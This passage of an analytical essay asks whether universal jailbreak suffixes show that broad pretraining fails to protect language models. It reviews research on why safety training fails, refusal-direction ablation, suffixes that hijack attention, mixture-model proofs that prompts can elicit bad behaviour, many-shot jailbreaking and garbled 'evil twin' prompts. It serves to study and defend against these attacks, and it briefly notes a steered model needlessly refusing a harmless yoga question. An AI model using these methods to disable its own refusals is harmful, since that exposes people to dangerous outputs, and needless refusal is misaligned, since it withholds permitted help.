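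The two cases differ most in whether there is a clear right answer. When KataGo misjudges a ring, the rules of Go show that it is wrong. A chat model that answers a request it should have refused may have understood the request perfectly well, and usually must understand it to give an answer that an attacker would want. The model has failed to follow the developer's policy, which came from safety training. Someone could therefore accept everything in the table and still deny that a suffix exposes a gap in what the model learned from its broad data.

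This also affects measurement. Gleave (2024), in *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, described tests on models that sort text into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email. He liked these tasks because the label is right before the attack and either right or wrong afterward, so nobody has to debate whether an answer was harmful. In that respect, they are more like Go than refusals are.

In the same talk, Gleave was more hopeful about suffixes than his remark about ChatGPT three months earlier suggested. He thought a model with the right internal representation shouldn't fall for them, and enough adversarial training should eliminate them if developers had the computing power. FAR.AI's *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024) gives this some support. It reports that size alone did little for robustness, but that there were clear trends with size once the models had adversarial training.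 Gleave was more worried about social-engineering jailbreaks, such as getting the model to play a character, which might get worse as models pick up more of the accidental patterns in their data. If he is right, suffixes are a poor stand-in for jailbreaks in general, and a defense against either kind of attack may not work against the other.

### How far suffixes should lower confidence in breadth

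Suppose, despite these differences, that a universal suffix does count as a blind spot of the relevant kind. That refutes the strongest version of the breadth hypothesis. It can't refute the modest version, that broad training makes blind spots rarer or harder to find, but it can make that claim less likely, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. If *h* is the probability of the claim beforehand, *p* is the probability of researchers finding universal suffixes if the claim is true, and *q* is the probability of their finding them if it is false, the probability of the claim afterward is

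*ph* / (*ph* + *q*(1 − *h*))

Someone who starts at even odds and thinks researchers would almost certainly find suffixes if breadth gave no protection might set *q* at 0.95. The result then depends on *p*, how likely researchers would be to find suffixes if breadth did protect. The numbers in the table are only illustrations.

| Probability of finding suffixes if breadth protects | Confidence afterward, starting from 50% | Confidence afterward, starting from 80% |
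|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 24% | 56% |
| 0.6 | 39% | 72% |
| 0.9 | 49% | 79% |

If the probability is 0.3, the suffixes are serious evidence against the claim, and a person who was undecided should now think it probably false, but at 0.9 they hardly matter. People who agree about every experiment can therefore disagree about what the suffixes show. The probability depends on how many people were looking for suffixes as well as on how strong the protection is.

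Suppose that each team searching for a universal suffix has a 50% chance of finding one without protection, and that breadth cuts this to 10%. If three teams search independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5% without protection and 27.1% with it. Someone who began with even odds that breadth protects should lower that to 24% after learning of a success. If twenty teams search, the chances are almost 100% and 87.8%, and the same person should lower their estimate only to 47%, even though breadth protects just as much against each search. With enough teams searching, at least one will almost certainly find a suffix either way, so the news that one exists is almost no evidence about how rare they are.

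Failed searches should also count. If four teams fail before a fifth succeeds, the probability of that sequence is about 0.066 with protection and 0.031 without it, so the complete record would favor protection. But the failed searches before GCG add little support for protection, because Zou and colleagues' comparison on Llama-2 showed that the older methods were weak.

It would help to know what people expected in advance, but there seems to be no good record. When Gleave began the Go project, about half the people who spoke to him about it thought he was extremely unlikely to find a vulnerability. The other half thought vulnerabilities obviously existed and saw no point in demonstrating them. Both groups were usually very confident, and he later wished he had done even an informal survey. Zou and colleagues called it surprising that suffixes transferred so well between models, which is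 different from being surprised that they exist.

The case against breadth therefore works only if *p* is low, and there are at least two arguments that it is not. If suffixes only defeat safety training, broad pretraining would not stop them, and *p* should be close to *q*. If breadth makes attacks harder but not impossible, *p* should also be high, because many capable researchers were searching for attacks and had the weights of the models they attacked.

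## The view that suffixes defeat refusal training and leave pretraining untouched

A suffix usually produces an answer that fits the request. When a suffix gets a model to give a lentil soup recipe it had refused, the model still recalls the ingredients and puts the steps in order, so only the refusal is missing. If this description is right, the suffix got past a thin layer of narrow refusal training, while what the model learned in broad pretraining kept working. The suffixes might then even support the breadth hypothesis, because only the narrow training failed.

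Saying that the model "understands" the request means only that its answer depends on the request in the right way. Early studies assumed even this more than they tested it. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) set out much of the argument in *Jailbroken*, but they counted any on-topic answer as a successful attack and did not score its quality, reporting only that the answers often seemed informative and accurate.

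### Two ways for safety training to fail

Wei and colleagues tested hand-written jailbreaks on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. They distinguish jailbreaks, which draw out something the model is able to do, from most adversarial examples, which cause errors. They propose two reasons why safety training fails to prevent jailbreaks.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" attributes some jailbreaks to competing objectives. Developers train the same model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can set these aims against one another. For example, the user can tell the model to begin its answer with a cheerful phrase of agreement. The instruction looks harmless, so the model follows it, and the agreeable opening then makes a refusal unlikely, as it does in GCG attacks. This worked on 22% of 32 harmful requests to GPT-4. The rate was 6% when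 the required opening was just "Hello!", so the content of the opening mattered, although the difference amounts to only about five requests.

The other reason is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can follow requests in forms it never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues wrote requests in Base64, a standard code that turns data into letters and digits. GPT-4 was vulnerable because it had learned enough to read the code, and it complied with 34% of the requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with 3%, mostly because it couldn't read the code, and 91% of its answers were too unclear to count either way.

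This second explanation is a problem for the view that broad pretraining protects models, because if pretraining gets broader and safety training stays the same, there are more inputs that the model can handle but hasn't been trained to refuse. Wei and colleagues conclude that scale alone won't solve the problem, and that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) makes the same diagnosis for newer models, describing safety training as relatively limited and prone to overfitting to the patterns it contains.

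Training against one kind of attack didn't carry over well to others. Attacks that asked Claude v1.3 to play a character almost never worked, and there is evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role play. Yet for each of the 32 requests, at least one of 28 attacks succeeded. Similarly, KataGo's defenders trained it on one form of the ring, and it lost to another.

A suffix could work for either reason. It is designed to make the model begin with an affirmative reply, and it also looks unlike anything a developer would put in safety training. Wei and colleagues could not separate the two explanations in GPT-4 or Claude because they lacked access to the models' weights and training data. Researchers have since been able to look more closely using open models.

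### The first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. When they gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful requests, 96.1% of its answers started with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They also measured, token by token, how much the chat model's predictions on prewritten harmful answers differed from the pretrained model's. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

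The pretrained model hardly needed safety training to continue a refusal. Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the experimenters started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". It had learned from pretraining that text beginning with a refusal rarely goes on to provide the requested help. Safety training could therefore get most of its effect by making such an opening more likely.

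Refusal training might change little beyond the first token because the probabilities of successive tokens multiply. Lowering the probability of a harmful answer's first token from 0.5 to 0.001 makes the whole answer 500 times less likely, even if every later token is as probable as before. The training examples don't correct this, since people seldom write refusals that start halfway through a harmful answer. If someone gets the model past the first token, the rest of the answer comes from something close to the original pretrained model.

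Qi and colleagues tested this by training Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 such unnatural examples, in which the answer starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. They also included ordinary requests to preserve the model's other behavior. The table gives the attack success rates before and after this training.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
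| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, on the 330 requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, on AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |

So a small change in safety training, with no change to pretraining, removed much of the weakness, as the view predicts. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar improvement from a different training method. That method suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly in total as a standard method did, and still 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens of the answer.

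The GCG rows, however, show a smaller improvement than the others. Deeper training almost eliminated the success of attacks that supply an opening, but it only halved the success of suffixes on the 330 requests. If suffixes did no more than produce an affirmative opening, a model that can recover from such openings should resist suffixes about as well as it resists the other attacks. Perhaps the suffixes also weaken the model's tendency to recover.

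### The refusal direction

As a language model processes a token, each layer updates a long list of numbers, called its activations, that represents the token in its context. One can treat the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction in this space that controls refusal. They ran a chat model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

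*r* = *m*(harmful) − *m*(harmless)

The difference *r* is the refusal direction. Each layer, and each of the last few token positions before the answer, gives a slightly different *r*, so the team kept the one that controlled refusal best on a separate set of instructions.

Suppose activations had only two numbers. If the harmful requests average (4, 5) and the harmless ones (1, 1), the refusal direction is (3, 4). It has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives a direction of length 1, which is *u* = (0.6, 0.8). A particular harmful request at *x* = (5, 5) has a component along this direction of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, compared with 1.4 for the average harmless request. To remove the direction, one subtracts this component:

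*x*′ = *x* − (*u* · *x*)*u*

Here, *x*′ is (5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). Its component along *u* is zero, and its component at right angles to *u* is unchanged.

Arditi and colleagues removed the direction at every layer in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the share of harmful requests that the model answered with a stock refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share of answers that an automated classifier judged safe fell from 97% to 15%. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. When asked for the health benefits of yoga, one model replied that such information could be dangerous.

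Abilities other than refusal mostly survived. After removal, the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 model's score fell from 79.9% to 79.8% on a broad test of knowledge and from 91.2% to 90.8% on school mathematics. Exceptions included a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which lost about six points in mathematics. All the models did somewhat worse on a test of truthfulness, which includes questions about conspiracy theories and stereotypes that are close to topics models refuse. These results are better evidence of intact understanding than the impression that jailbroken answers read well, but they come from altering the model's activations directly and not from a suffix.

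Arditi and colleagues tested the suffixes in a much smaller experiment, using one suffix on one model with 1.8 billion parameters. Harmful requests kept a strong component along the refusal direction with a random string added, but the suffix reduced that component to about the level of harmless requests.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, tested the idea on a much larger scale. For each of four models, they generated 10,000 suffixes, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests. They tried the suffixes on the other requests and recorded which attempts worked. For each attempt, they measured how far the suffix moved the model's activations against the refusal direction, which they call the suffix push, and how far it moved them sideways. If a suffix moves the request in the two-number example from (5,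 5) to (3, 0), its component along *u* falls from 7 to 1.8. The push is then 5.2 (Ball and colleagues use a different scale), and the sideways shift is 1.4.

They also measured how similar each new request was to the one they had optimized the suffix for. If suffixes work by exploiting something about a request's subject, they should carry over best to similar requests.

The table compares push and similarity by how much a one-standard-deviation increase in each multiplies the odds of success. The last two columns give the share of variation in success that the push, the sideways shift and the request's starting position together account for.

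| Model | Odds: push | Odds: similarity | Explained by push, shift and position | Explained by similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | × 13 | × 1.9 | 69% | 5% |
| Vicuna-13B | × 18 | × 1.1 | 50% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B | × 35 | × 1.9 | 59% | 4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | × 3.6 | × 1.3 | 19% | 1% |

In all four models, the push predicts success far better than similarity does. When Ball and colleagues put the push, the shift and the starting position into one analysis, the push had the largest effect in every model except Vicuna, where the request's starting position along the refusal direction mattered more. The weak effect of similarity suggests that a universal suffix acts on something many refusals share, whatever the request is about, as one would expect if the suffix disables a general-purpose refusal mechanism.

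These are correlations, and for Llama-3.2 they leave most of the variation unexplained. The push might be just a sign that the model is about to comply. Arditi and colleagues' experiments make this less likely, since changing the component along the direction changes whether the model refuses. But the experiments don't show that suffixes work only through the push.

### The tokens just before the answer

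Chat software places a few special tokens between the user's message and the model's answer. These tokens mark whose turn it is and have no content of their own, but the model begins its answer from them, so they must carry what it has gathered from the message. They receive this information through attention, the part of each layer in which a token takes in a weighted mixture of information from earlier tokens. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied how suffixes affect this step in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*.

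Researchers generated 1,200 suffixes on Gemma2-2B, an open model from Google, optimizing each for a single request. They then tried the suffixes on 741 harmful instructions. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the instructions, and the best worked on 20% to 60%. An automated grader scored the quality of the harmful answers, so an affirmative opening followed by nothing useful did not count as a success.

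The team took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked attention from the suffix to the special tokens, and nearly all the attacks then failed. Blocking attention from the suffix to other parts of the text had much less effect. To check whether the suffix needs the special tokens only to produce the word "Sure", the team repeated the test with an affirmative opening already in place. For most suffixes, blocking attention to the special tokens still defeated more than 60% of the attacks. This supports the suspicion, raised by Qi and colleagues' results, that a suffix does more than start the answer.

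The team also ran the test in reverse. They paired 300 failed attacks with successful ones on the same instructions and copied the attention output at the special tokens from the successful run into the failed one. The model then complied in most pairs, so the change at those few tokens is usually enough for the attack to work, as well as necessary.

To measure how strongly a suffix controls these tokens, Ben-Tov and colleagues calculated a dominance score. If *y* is everything that attention adds at the last special token in some layer, and *s* is the part that comes from the suffix, the score is

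(*s* · *y*) / (*y* · *y*)

The scores of all parts of the input add up to 1. GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as other additions to a request, including hand-written instructions to comply. In some layers, the suffix accounted for almost all of the total, leaving almost none for the request.

Suffixes with higher dominance scores also tended to work on more instructions. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between dominance and universality was 0.55 in the layer where it was strongest (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62). This correlation is moderate, so dominance leaves much of the variation in universality unexplained. The pattern remained when the team looked only at attempts the model had refused, so the high scores weren't simply a result of the attacks succeeding.

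The mechanism also suggests a defense. The team weakened the strongest 1% of the attention links between the user's message and the special tokens, without knowing whether a suffix was present. On a set of attacks that had succeeded 60% of the time, this reduced the success rate to 9% for Gemma2-2B, 16% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 24% for Llama-3.1-8B. Scores on general tests fell by at most about two percentage points. The suffixes therefore depend on attention links that the models mostly don't need for ordinary requests.

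This evidence complicates the claim that the model still understands the request. When the model starts its answer, the suffix has largely displaced the request's influence. The answer is still about the request, so later tokens presumably draw on the request directly. If so, the suffix disrupts the step that should turn a harmful request into a refusal, but leaves the information needed to answer available in the text.

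### Whether refusal is a separate layer

Refusal depends partly on what models learn in pretraining, so it is too simple to describe refusal training as a thin layer on top. Arditi and colleagues took the refusal directions of four chat models and looked for them in the pretrained models those chat models were built from. The pretrained models don't refuse anything, yet their activations lay strongly along the direction for harmful requests and weakly for harmless ones, much as in the chat models. They had therefore already learned a distinction that safety training later connected to refusing. Qi and colleagues' result with supplied openings also supports this, since the pretrained model could already continue a refusal.

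Safety training may thus add little more than a link between two things the model learned from broad data. Defenders of the view can accept this and say that the suffix breaks the link. But whether they are right depends on what the "refusal direction" represents. Arditi and colleagues, who use that term, acknowledge that they don't know, and that it might stand for harm or danger. Ball and colleagues say the same kind of direction is the model's internal representation of harmfulness. If that is right, a suffix that pushes against it makes a harmful request look harmless to the model. The model would then be failing to recognize something it learned to recognize in pretraining, which is much closer to KataGo's misjudgment of a ring.

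The available evidence favors separate representations of harmfulness and refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in several languages, summarizes 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues, who found one direction for harmfulness at the end of the instruction and another for refusal at the tokens after it. By this account, a jailbreak can suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. Arditi and colleagues mention an earlier study in which suffixes barely changed a representation of harmfulness. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), the experimenters interrupted a harmful answer with the marker that opens the assistant's turn and examined the activations there. Harmful text became easier to tell from harmless text as the answer went on. A model's activations can therefore clearly indicate that its text is harmful while it continues to write it.

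Refusal also has more than one component. According to *Minionese*, Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that families of directions can control it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and claims that the model lacks an ability. Each category has its own direction, and the safety-related directions are closer together. However, pushing a model along any of them had a similar effect and produced the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. One shared component and several additional ones would explain both findings, and why one suffix can undo many refusals but not all.

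Arditi and colleagues also found that removing the refusal direction doesn't always stop a model from refusing. Llama-2 comes with a standard written instruction, placed before the user's message, that tells it to be safe and avoid harmful content. After the team removed the refusal direction from the 7-billion-parameter model, it complied with 79.9% of harmful requests without this instruction and 22.6% with it. Perhaps the instruction still worked because the model could still understand it. But the same text had almost no effect on the Qwen models, and the team could not explain the difference.

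### Larger models

The studies of how suffixes work used small models. Ball and colleagues used models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, Ben-Tov and colleagues used models with 1.5 to 8 billion, and Arditi and colleagues examined a suffix in only one model, with 1.8 billion. The refusal direction itself has been easier to find in larger models, up to 72 billion parameters, and researchers still use it. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), for instance, extracts it in essentially the same way from two newer models with about 8 billion parameters each. But finding the direction in a large model doesn't show that suffixes defeat that model by pushing against that direction.

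The existing results show no clear trend with model size either. The push predicted success least well in the smallest of Ball and colleagues' four models and best in a medium-sized one, but the models came from different developers and had different safety training, which could easily matter more than size. In the Llama-2 family, removing the refusal direction worked less well on larger models when the standard safety instruction was present. Success fell from 22.6% at 7 billion parameters to 4.4% at 70 billion. Without the instruction, the rates were 79.9% and 62.9%. Larger Qwen models showed no such decline.

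Wei and colleagues' experiment with Base64 shows that more capable models can have weaknesses that less capable ones lack, which is a reason to expect some differences between them. Larger models might also connect refusal to more of what they know, which would make it harder to disable through a single direction in their activations. Nobody can check this in a commercial model without access to its activations, so the account of how suffixes work is an extrapolation for those models.

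### What the view saves

If this view is right and suffixes break a link made by safety training, they do not refute the strongest version of the breadth hypothesis. They are also only weak evidence against the modest version, because researchers would be about equally likely to find suffixes whether or not broad pretraining protects models from blind spots.

This defense could make the hypothesis untestable, however. Nearly everything users want from a chat model, including answering questions at all, depends on training after pretraining. If the hypothesis's supporters can blame that later training for the failure to refuse, they could blame it for almost any failure. They therefore need to say beforehand which abilities they expect broad pretraining to protect. The obvious prediction is that optimized strings should do much less damage on tasks that involve no refusal.

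Later training doesn't always have narrow effects. GPT-4 followed instructions written in Base64, although its developers probably didn't train it on many of those. Instruction-following spread to forms of text the model knew from pretraining, but refusal spread less well. So it isn't enough to say that refusal failed because its training was narrow. One possible reason for the difference is that following an instruction usually agrees with what pretraining makes likely, while refusing often goes against it. Another is that developers trained refusal on less varied examples. Only the second supports the claim that suffixes confirm the danger of narrow training.

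To test whether broader safety training makes suffix attacks harder, developers could train one copy of a pretrained model on a narrow range of safety examples and another on a broad range of the same total size, then measure how much computing power an attacker needs against each. Qi and colleagues' retraining comes closest to this experiment, but it made refusals reach further into the answer instead of covering more kinds of request, and they tested only one model. Wei and colleagues suggest including human values in pretraining, which would give refusal some of the breadth it lacks.

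Until developers do something like this, the view offers little reassurance about deployed chat models. A model can represent a request as harmful and have learned what a refusal looks like, but still answer because a nonsense suffix has broken the connection between the two. The model's broad knowledge then makes the harmful answer more useful to the attacker.

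## The view that broad pretraining itself supplies what suffixes exploit

A model can write a threatening letter because it was pretrained to predict web text, which includes threatening letters. Safety training makes the model unlikely to answer with such a letter, but may leave the ability to write one in place. If so, broad pretraining helps cause jailbreaks. The more kinds of text a model has learned to continue, the more safety training has to suppress, and a suitable prompt can bring the suppressed text back.

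This view goes further than the idea that suffixes get past a thin layer of refusal training. Wei and colleagues' Base64 experiment had already suggested that broad pretraining gives attackers more ways to phrase a request. On this view, broad pretraining also supplies the behavior the attacker wants.

### A mixture of two writers

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned this idea into a theorem. They treat a language model as a probability distribution over text and split it into two parts:

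*P* = *αP*₋ + (1 − *α*)*P*₊

Here *P*₋ is the ill-behaved part, *P*₊ is the well-behaved part, and *α* is the weight of the ill-behaved part before any prompt. It is as if one of two writers produced each text, with the ill-behaved writer chosen with probability *α*. The split is natural for a pretrained model because its training text came from many sources, which can be sorted into better and worse behaved.

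A prompt changes the weights. If the ill-behaved writer was more likely to have written the prompt, that writer is also more likely to continue it. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favor of the ill-behaved part after the prompt are

[*α* / (1 − *α*)] × [*P*₋(prompt) / *P*₊(prompt)]

Suppose the ill-behaved part has a weight of 0.001, so the odds against it are 999 to 1, and each token of the prompt is *e*^0.5, or about 1.65, times as probable under that part as under the other, a difference of 0.5 nats. The two parts reach even odds after ln 999 / 0.5 tokens, or about 14. The table shows the weight of the ill-behaved part as the prompt gets longer, both for this case and for a starting weight of one in a million.

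| Tokens in the prompt | Weight, starting from 0.001 | Weight, starting from 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 7 | 3.2% | 0.003% |
| 14 | 52% | 0.1% |
| 21 | 97% | 3.5% |
| 28 | 99.9% | 55% |

Making the ill-behaved part a thousand times less likely only doubles the length of the prompt attackers need. Safety training that looks extremely thorough in ordinary use may therefore add little protection against them.

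The theorem makes this general. Wolf and colleagues score each sentence from −1 to +1 for some behavior, such as politeness, and make three assumptions:

- The ill-behaved part has some weight, however small.
- After any prompt, the next sentence from the ill-behaved part has an average score of at most *γ*, which is a negative number.
- In text sampled from the ill-behaved part, each new sentence favors that part over the well-behaved part by more than *β* nats on average, however much text came before.

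Under these assumptions, for any small number *ε*, some prompt brings the whole model's average score below *γ* + *ε*. The required length, in sentences, is

(1/*β*)(ln(1/*α*) + ln(1/*ε*) + ln 4)

The proof also shows how to build the prompt, which is to sample it from the ill-behaved part.

Nobody can extract the two parts from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used a stand-in, a copy of Llama-2-13B-Chat trained to be disagreeable. They sampled text from the copy and gave it to the original as a prompt. From their measurements, they estimated that about three sentences would be enough to change the original's behavior, and it changed at about that length. A standard safety instruction at the start delayed the change by about one sentence. This fits the theory, but the experiment measured whether the model would express disagreeable attitudes, not whether it would refuse a dangerous request.

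Wolf and colleagues also ran the experiment on the pretrained model, where *β* was about five times smaller than for the chat model. They therefore conjecture that safety training may make bad behavior rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behavior, so that each sentence of a bad prompt has more effect. If training reduced *α* from 0.001 to one in a million in the example above, but raised *β* from 0.5 to 2.5 nats per token, a bad prompt would need 6 tokens instead of 14 to reach even odds.

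### Assumptions that real models may break

The first assumption is hard to avoid, because a language model assigns at least a tiny probability to almost any text. The other two assumptions are more doubtful.

The model may have no part that behaves badly after every prompt. Qi and colleagues found that even a pretrained model with no safety training rarely gave a harmful answer once its reply had started with a refusal. This probably doesn't matter much, since the result only requires the ill-behaved part to behave badly after the prompt the attacker uses.

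The third assumption matters more, because bad text might stop providing new evidence after a while if a well-behaved writer could plausibly have quoted it or be about to object to it. Wolf and colleagues show that a version of their result holds if the evidence per sentence shrinks slowly, but the prompt may then have to be much longer. Safety training can also undermine this assumption directly. After Qi and colleagues' retraining, a well-behaved writer might also produce a harmful opening, so such an opening became weaker evidence for the ill-behaved part. This fits their finding that the retraining helped more against supplied openings than against suffixes.

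A chat model also may not update the way a mixture would. The mixture treats all earlier text as evidence about a single writer, whereas a chat model's input has markers that separate the user's words from the model's. Developers can train the model to answer a rude user politely, however long the user goes on. Wolf and colleagues extend their result to conversations, where the model's own polite replies count as evidence for the well-behaved part of the mixture and the attacker has to write more to outweigh them. But they still assume that the user's text and the model's text update the same pair of weights.

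Finally, the theorem shows that a prompt exists, but not that an attacker without the ill-behaved part can find it. In 2026, FAR.AI tested four commercial models with about 1,500 combinations of known jailbreaks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood them all, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, said in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The test left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, and Gleave thinks a determined attacker can still break all four models. The theorem also covers only the model, while commercial systems have separate monitors that read the model's input and output.

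### Harmful answers that alignment leaves in place

A second statistical argument does not rely on the two writers. *Mission Impossible*, a 2024 conference paper by Su, Kempe and Ullrich, divides a prompt into a concept, such as baking a cake, and a query, such as "Tell me how to". The attacker may change only the query.

Their first result is that a model that imitates its pretraining text well on average must also imitate the harmful portion fairly well, unless that portion is very small. Suppose the average error is 0.02 on a scale from 0 (perfect imitation) to 1 (the worst possible). If a tenth of the prompts concern harmful topics, the average error on those can't exceed 0.02 / 0.1 = 0.2. If only one prompt in a hundred does, the limit is 2, which is above the maximum possible error, so the result no longer guarantees that the model has learned harmful text.

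The second result, from Su and colleagues, is a lower bound on the chance that an attacker can jailbreak a model after safety training. They assume that the harmful answers learned in pretraining remain possible, though perhaps very improbable, and they call a model jailbroken on a concept if the total probability of harmful answers passes a small threshold. The bound rises with the attacker's power to shift the model's answers and with the number of harmful answers relative to safe ones. A harmful request usually has many possible harmful answers, while developers write only a limited number of safe ones.

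This is weaker support than the paper's title suggests. Su and colleagues assume that an attacker can find a query that moves the answers some distance toward the harmful region, but much of the dispute is over whether such queries exist. The number of possible harmful answers also matters less than how probable they are, since a model could have a million of them and still give them almost no probability. The bound allows for this, because it becomes uninformative if safety training concentrates models in a sufficiently safe region.

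Su and colleagues also used the argument to improve safety training. The usual methods penalize a model for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself. This keeps the model useful but also helps keep harmful answers possible. For harmful requests, the team instead penalized it for drifting from how the earlier version would respond to a safer form of the request. The success rate of GCG fell from 53.0% to 47.5% on HarmBench and from 47% to 38% on 100 AdvBench requests. These drops are in the direction the argument predicts, but they are small and could easily have other explanations.

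### Inferring who is writing

Neither argument explains why a model trained to predict text would come to behave like several writers. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Gleave suggests that models have too few parameters to memorize all their training text, so they need a simpler model of "who's writing this text, what are they trying to do". Some can apparently identify individual writers. Gleave has heard from published authors who gave a model a paragraph from an unpublished book, and it named them as the writer. If a prompt gets the model to continue in the style of someone who always agrees and gives detailed answers, it has jailbroken the model.

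This explains many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills a long prompt with repeated material such as examples of the model complying. Each example is more probable if the writer always complies, so the evidence adds up as it does in the mixture. According to Gleave, the attack also works because safety training mostly uses short conversations. A very long one is unlike anything in that training, and the number of possible conversations grows exponentially with length.

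According to the show's notes, Gleave also thinks that pretraining forms a model's representations of values, and that later training mostly moves the model among personas it already has. If so, broad pretraining supplies the personas a jailbreak can call up. But he treats this as a source of hypotheses and wouldn't rely on it to predict what a particular model will do. He also says that current models are no longer well described as predictors of internet text, because later training now makes up a larger share of the total.

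### Strings that no writer would produce

All of this applies most easily to prompts that people can read. Wolf and colleagues' prompts are samples of ordinary bad behavior, and a persona is a kind of person. But a typical suffix doesn't look like anything a person would write, well-behaved or not.

The mixture argument doesn't require a plausible prompt, though, because only the ratio of the prompt's probabilities under the two parts matters. Suppose a string has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ under the well-behaved part and 10⁻³⁶ under the ill-behaved part. Both parts would almost never produce it, but it is 10,000 times as probable under the ill-behaved part. If the odds were 999 to 1 against the ill-behaved part before the string, they become about 10 to 1 in favor after it.

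Such a ratio could arise in two ways. The string might contain fragments that really are more common in one kind of text, in which case the model is using something it learned. Or the model might have no sound basis for either estimate, and the search might have found, among an enormous number of possible strings, one for which the estimates differ by accident. Telling these apart requires knowing whether text that looks like noise to people is meaningful to models.

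Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, looked for nonsense prompts that have the same effect on a model as readable ones. They took 100 ordinary instructions, such as a request to describe how stars form, and had Vicuna-7B write 100 answers to each. Then they used GCG to search for another prompt that made those answers as probable as possible. They measured how far each new prompt was from the original by the average drop in the answers' log-probability, in nats. For the star instruction, the search produced a garbled string containing the words "of stars", with a drop of 4.4. GPT-4, given the same answers and asked to guess the instruction, produced a sensible paraphrase about what leads to new stars, but the drop was 16.3, so the garbled string was much closer to the original by this measure.

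The garbled prompts also worked on other models. GPT-4 graded 14 models' answers to the 100 prompts, and the table shows how many received the top grade for answering the original instruction faithfully.

| Model | Top grades out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, used in the search | 71 |
| Gemini Pro | 75 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 64 |
| GPT-4 | 62 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36 |

These suffixes work as well on Gemini Pro as on Vicuna, which would be unlikely if they exploited an accident of Vicuna's parameters. The models must have learned something in common that makes the suffixes informative.

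However, the best searches began from GPT-4's readable guess and changed it token by token, and the resulting prompts beat the guess on 92% of instructions. Prompts from searches that began with arbitrary tokens beat it on only 54%, which is about even. Melamed and colleagues used prompts from the first kind of search in the transfer test, so some of the transfer may come from words that survived from the guess. But the strange tokens also mattered, since replacing a token with a placeholder usually changed the effect of a garbled prompt more than that of a natural one.

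Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, included a control for words that survived from the original text. They searched for garbled versions of short passages that two small models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, could turn back into the originals. Each search started with the passage's own words, shuffled, plus some stray punctuation. They then asked models ordinary questions about the garbled passages. One set of passages described things that don't exist, so models couldn't answer from memory. The other came from 100 easy mathematics problems.

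| Model | Facts: original | Facts: shuffled | Facts: garbled | Math: original | Math: shuffled | Math: garbled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, used in the search | 89% | 55% | 93% | 85% | 20% | 42% |
| Vicuna-7B, used in the search | 96% | 40% | 86% | 63% | 12% | 20% |
| Llama-3-8B | 99% | 29% | 63% | 58% | 18% | 50% |
| Llama-3-70B | 97% | 73% | 93% | 100% | 38% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 61% | 88% | 95% | 25% | 53% |
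| Average of five models not used in the search | 98% | 54% | 80% | 88% | 27% | 54% |

If models only picked out keywords, they should have done no better on garbled passages than on shuffled ones, but their average score on the mathematics problems was twice as high with the garbled versions. The search had added something that models not used in it could also read. This ability comes at least partly from pretraining. Duan and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B without chat training, and when given eight worked examples, it answered 42% of the garbled problems, compared with 87% of the originals.

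However, the garbled passages keep some meaningful content. In one, a problem about starfish contains the words "starfish" and "arms" and the numbers 7, 5 and 14 in their original order. A patient person might solve it too. The search may have partly undone the shuffling, in which case the strings are less unnatural than they look.

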